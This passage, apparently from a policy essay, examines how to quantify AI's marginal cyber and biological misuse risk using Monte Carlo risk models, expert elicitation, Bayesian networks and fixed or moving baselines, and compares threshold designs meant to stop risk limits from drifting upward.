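where $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ the damage from each success.

They then estimate every factor as it would be without AI. They start from base rates, meaning how often something has happened in the past, and adjust them using case studies and incident reports. A specialist reviews the estimates. To test this review, the researchers gave one specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning. The specialist objected to all three.

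Real incidents provide too little evidence of what AI adds, so they next take two benchmarks of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, and rank the tasks by difficulty. In the fifth step, they ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest one an AI model can complete, and to estimate the probability that an attacker using that model would get through each stage of the attack. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for the ransomware scenario, discussed their disagreements and then answered again. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

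The researchers combine the answers using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible annual damage. The researchers run the simulation for the world with AI and the world without, and the difference is AI's marginal risk against a pre-AI baseline. The next table shows a single round with invented numbers.

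| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected annual damage | $50 million | $173 million |

Damage more than triples, although no single factor rises by more than 60%. The chance of success rises by only 3 percentage points, far short of the 25 that Raman and colleagues would count as a breach. A controlled trial could measure that rise, but not the changes in how many people become criminals or how often they attack, because trial participants don't make those decisions.

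Small gains at each stage of an attack also multiply into a larger gain in the overall chance of success, because the attacker has to get through every stage. An attack with five stages and a 60% chance at each succeeds about 8% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 70%, the attack succeeds about 17% of the time.

### What the cyber models found

In the models, the best AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies.

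The fall may be partly an artefact of how the estimates were made. Murray and colleagues used human experts only for ransomware attacks on small companies. For the rest, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts. These simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. If the baseline includes a small chance of enormous losses and the AI estimate leaves it out, the average falls even if AI makes no difference to a typical attack.

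Human and simulated experts also disagreed about the ransomware scenario they both assessed. The humans estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their quantity estimates, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is about one-eleventh as large, so disagreements of this size could account for most of the gap.

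Murray and colleagues advise against using the figures for decisions without further validation. The models assume that attackers have full access to AI and that defences stay the same, which both tend to raise the estimates. The models may also miss rare, extremely costly attacks, which would lower the estimates. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, nobody had yet checked the models against real incidents, and using human experts for one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

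One commenter on that summary doubted that multiplying so many estimates was worthwhile, and suggested describing a model to experts and asking them directly how much damage it would cause. This would be quicker and avoid compounding errors. But a single answer doesn't show where two experts disagree, and finding those disagreements is one of SaferAI's main reasons for breaking the problem down.

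GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* combines a simpler risk model with a survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. Respondents considered a scenario in which widely available AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits. This roughly tripled their median estimate of the chance that a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Median expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold. The baseline appears to be a world without that one capability, rather than a world without AI. The survey was also a small pilot from 2025, before Claude Mythos, so its baseline is already out of date.

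### Berkeley's work on cyber thresholds

Jackson, Raman and colleagues, who work at the Berkeley centre that published the 2025 threshold recommendations, want developers to express cyber thresholds as probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also used to connect the factors in their models.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of which variables affect which others. Each node is a variable, such as how convincing a fraudulent email is, and has a list of possible states. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the second, and a table of probabilities records by how much.

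Suppose that half of all fraudulent emails are convincing, and that convincing ones succeed 10% of the time and crude ones 2%. Then 6% succeed overall. If AI raises the convincing share to 90%, the overall success rate rises to 9.2%. Analysts can also use the network to reason backwards from outcomes. Before AI, an email that succeeded had an 83% chance of being a convincing one.

A larger network can combine benchmark scores, incident data and expert opinion, and show which change would be most likely to push risk over a threshold. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a network for phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up information or access) include nodes for AI's language ability, the type of attacker, how often defences detect the messages and how quickly defenders adapt.

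The network's last node could have the states low, medium, high and intolerable, each with a probability. Releasing a stronger free model would then raise the probability of the intolerable state. With a post-AI baseline, the same release would make the next model look safer. The network approach works only if nobody redefines "intolerable" when updating the network.

Jackson and colleagues also give a sample threshold, mainly to illustrate the method. A model crosses it if it changes attackers' methods in a way that outpaces cyber defence or amounts to "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". A slow change could fail to meet the second condition however large it became, so protection against drift depends on the first. They would measure defence by how easily people can prevent attacks and recover from them, and this doesn't require a comparison with rival models.

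They criticise most company frameworks for comparing new models with existing AI, which they think could gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. The description fits Microsoft's policy but is too broad, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind use older baselines for biological weapons and several cyber thresholds have no stated baseline.

They acknowledge that a network needs regular maintenance and may not have enough data to be useful. It also cannot determine how much risk is intolerable, which they consider a question for society rather than statistics.

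### Why an estimate without AI gets harder to make

Both approaches need figures for attacks without AI, which recent data no longer provide. Jackson and colleagues recount that in August 2023, Google's security business Mandiant saw attackers using generative AI only in very limited ways. By January 2025, Google was reporting that attackers used it for phishing, malware development and many other tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Anyone estimating a no-AI baseline from 2026 incidents would have to guess how many would have happened without AI.

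Murray and colleagues mostly used older statistics, largely from before 2024. They argue that AI could not have made much difference then, because even in May 2024 GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench tasks. The Cybench result is weaker evidence for phishing, because a chatbot can write a persuasive email without being able to solve a hacking puzzle. Phishing by amateurs is also the scenario with the largest increase from current AI in their models. If criminals were already using chatbots in the baseline years, the true increase could be larger than estimated.

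Older data have the opposite problem, because they miss changes that had nothing to do with AI. Suppose one type of attack caused $50 million of damage in 2023 and $90 million in 2026. Simple subtraction attributes $40 million to AI. But if damage would have reached $70 million anyway, because criminals had found richer victims, AI added only $20 million. In general, if $R_t$ is the damage in year $t$ and $N_t$ is what it would have been without AI, then

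$$R_t - N_{2023} = (R_t - N_t) + (N_t - N_{2023}).$$

The first bracket is AI's effect and the second is everything else that has changed since 2023. Nobody can observe $N_t$, and the second bracket can matter more the older the baseline is. The second bracket could be negative if defences have improved. Murray and colleagues note that ransom payments and other costs can fluctuate wildly from year to year.

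A developer can avoid guessing $N_t$ by choosing a baseline year, such as 2023, and keeping its figures fixed. The comparison then shows how much risk has risen since that year, which is easier to establish than how much of the rise AI caused.

The problem is smaller for biological weapons. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. The no-AI estimate is therefore low, and errors in it matter less than they do for cybercrime.

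### Designs that resist drift

Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a harmful task with internet search and 70% succeed with the best free model. Ten groups attempt the task each decade. Two developers each want to release an open-weight model. 80% of novices succeed with the strong one and 40% with the weak one. The table shows the result of applying different rules to each model.

| Rule | Strong model | Weak model |
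|---|---|---|
| At most 25 points over the best free model | Allowed (+10) | Allowed (0) |
| At most 25 points over a fixed baseline of 10% | Breach (+70) | Breach (+30) |
| Report both figures | +70 and +10 | +30 and 0 |
| At most five successful attacks a decade | Breach (rises from 7 to 8) | Already exceeded (stays at 7) |
| Cap of 25 points on cumulative uplift | Breach | Allowed |
| Extra margin for open weights: 15 points over the best free model | Allowed (+10) | Allowed (0) |

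#### A baseline fixed by date

Tying the baseline to a set date is the simplest way to stop the threshold from drifting. The main examples are OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Anthropic's 2023 one. But as more weak models also cross the threshold, the developer has more reason to abandon the date. Anthropic has already dropped its 2023 baseline for known chemical and biological weapons.

Researchers might be able to make a fixed baseline easier to test by recording now how a large control group performs without AI, then comparing later groups with the stored results. They would lose the benefit of random assignment, because participants in 2030 would differ from those in 2026 in education and experience. They would also have to keep the tasks and scoring exactly the same.

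#### Reporting both baselines

Alaga and Chen ask developers to say which type of baseline they use. Developers could also report uplift against both pre-AI and post-AI baselines, but this would take more testing and a rule for cases where the two figures conflict. For example, a developer could use the post-AI figure to decide whether to release a model and the pre-AI figure to decide what safeguards it needs. Without a rule set in advance, a developer could publish both figures and act on whichever was more convenient.

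Anthropic's risk reports are a partial step towards estimating total risk. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February, it published the first report and promised a new one every three to six months with "an assessment of the overall level of risk". The reports are therefore meant to cover absolute risk as well as any marginal-risk argument Anthropic relies on. However, they cover only Anthropic's own models, so they cannot show the total for the industry, and Anthropic did not promise a numerical estimate in the announcement.

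Such an assessment can be hard to make. In the same announcement, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials have not settled the question either.

#### A ceiling on absolute risk

SaferAI wants regulators to set limits on expected harm, as they do for nuclear power. US nuclear regulators use a benchmark of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year. In the standard process described in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it measures any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly advises judging marginal risk against a stated risk tolerance, the amount of risk people have decided to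 accept. A small increase could then be unacceptable if the existing risk were already close to that amount.

A ceiling has to cover the total risk from all models, though, because a limit on each model would let the total grow as models are added. The nuclear benchmark has the same weakness. A country with 100 reactors that each meet it could still have about a 1% chance of core damage each year, and the chance would grow with every new reactor.

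The main drawback is that total risk is hard to measure. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviewed 27 estimates and put the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $100 billion, enough to cross some companies' damage thresholds, would raise the central estimate by 20%, the low end of the interval by 100%, and the high end by 10%. GovAI says the data are too incomplete to detect increases of this kind directly. These figures also describe current cybercrime, including any that already involves AI.

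Cybercrime would presumably exceed many possible ceilings even without AI. A useful limit would therefore have to apply to the part that AI adds, which again requires a no-AI baseline. An absolute ceiling suits biological weapons better, because their risk without AI is much closer to zero.

If downloaded models have already pushed total risk above the ceiling, no developer can bring it back down by withholding a new model. The rule would need to specify a response for that case, such as stronger public defences or a ban on any release that raises the risk further.

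#### A cap on cumulative uplift

Another possibility is to limit how far all available models together may raise success above a fixed starting point. Let $S_0$ be the success rate at the start, $C$ the cap and $S^*$ the success rate with the best free model. A new model that gives success rate $S_M$ would breach the cap if

$$S_M > \max(S_0 + C,\ S^*).$$

In the example, $S_0$ is 10% and $C$ is 25 points, so the limit starts at 35%. Free models already exceed that, at 70%, so the limit is now 70%. It allows the weak model, which adds nothing, but not the strong one. An ordinary threshold of 25 points over the best free model would have risen to 95%. Under this design, one irresponsible release would still raise the limit, but only to the level of that release.

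This design would be hard to enforce because, once free models had passed the cap, evaluators would need to detect very small improvements. A trial would need more than 30,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 71% success rate from a 70% one. Allowing a few percentage points for measurement error would make the rule practical, but each release could add that much, and drift would begin again. Developers might also rush to release models before rivals used up the cap.

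#### Resetting by an outside body

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review their own thresholds as risks accumulate. A government institute or another independent body could conduct these reviews instead, on a published schedule. For example, if the cap on total uplift were 25 points and free models already accounted for 15, the body could set the next year's allowance at 10.

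Each reset of the baseline would require staff, access to models and new estimates. At the cost SaferAI gives, human experts could assess nine scenarios for about $90,000, but one panel assessing them one at a time would take 72 weeks. Even a yearly reset might be too slow, because Kimi K3 noticeably raised the open-weight baseline for cyberattacks about six weeks after GLM-5.2 came out.

Companies and governments would also put the most pressure on the body when the remaining allowance was close to zero, which is when the limit would matter most. If the body responded by moving the starting point to the present, it would be officially accepting the drift. Publishing the original starting point alongside each new allowance would make such a move easier to notice.

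#### Extra margin for open-weight models

Raman et al. and Tse et al. both favour stricter limits for open-weight models. If evaluators expected later training and better tools to add 10 points, they could lower a 25-point threshold to 15. Some useful models would then stay closed. The margin could also be too small, because developers can't predict every improvement that others will make.

With a moving baseline, extra margin slows drift but does not stop it. If the 15 points were instead measured from a fixed baseline of 10%, no compliant open-weight model could raise novices' success rate above 25% at release, no matter how many developers released one.
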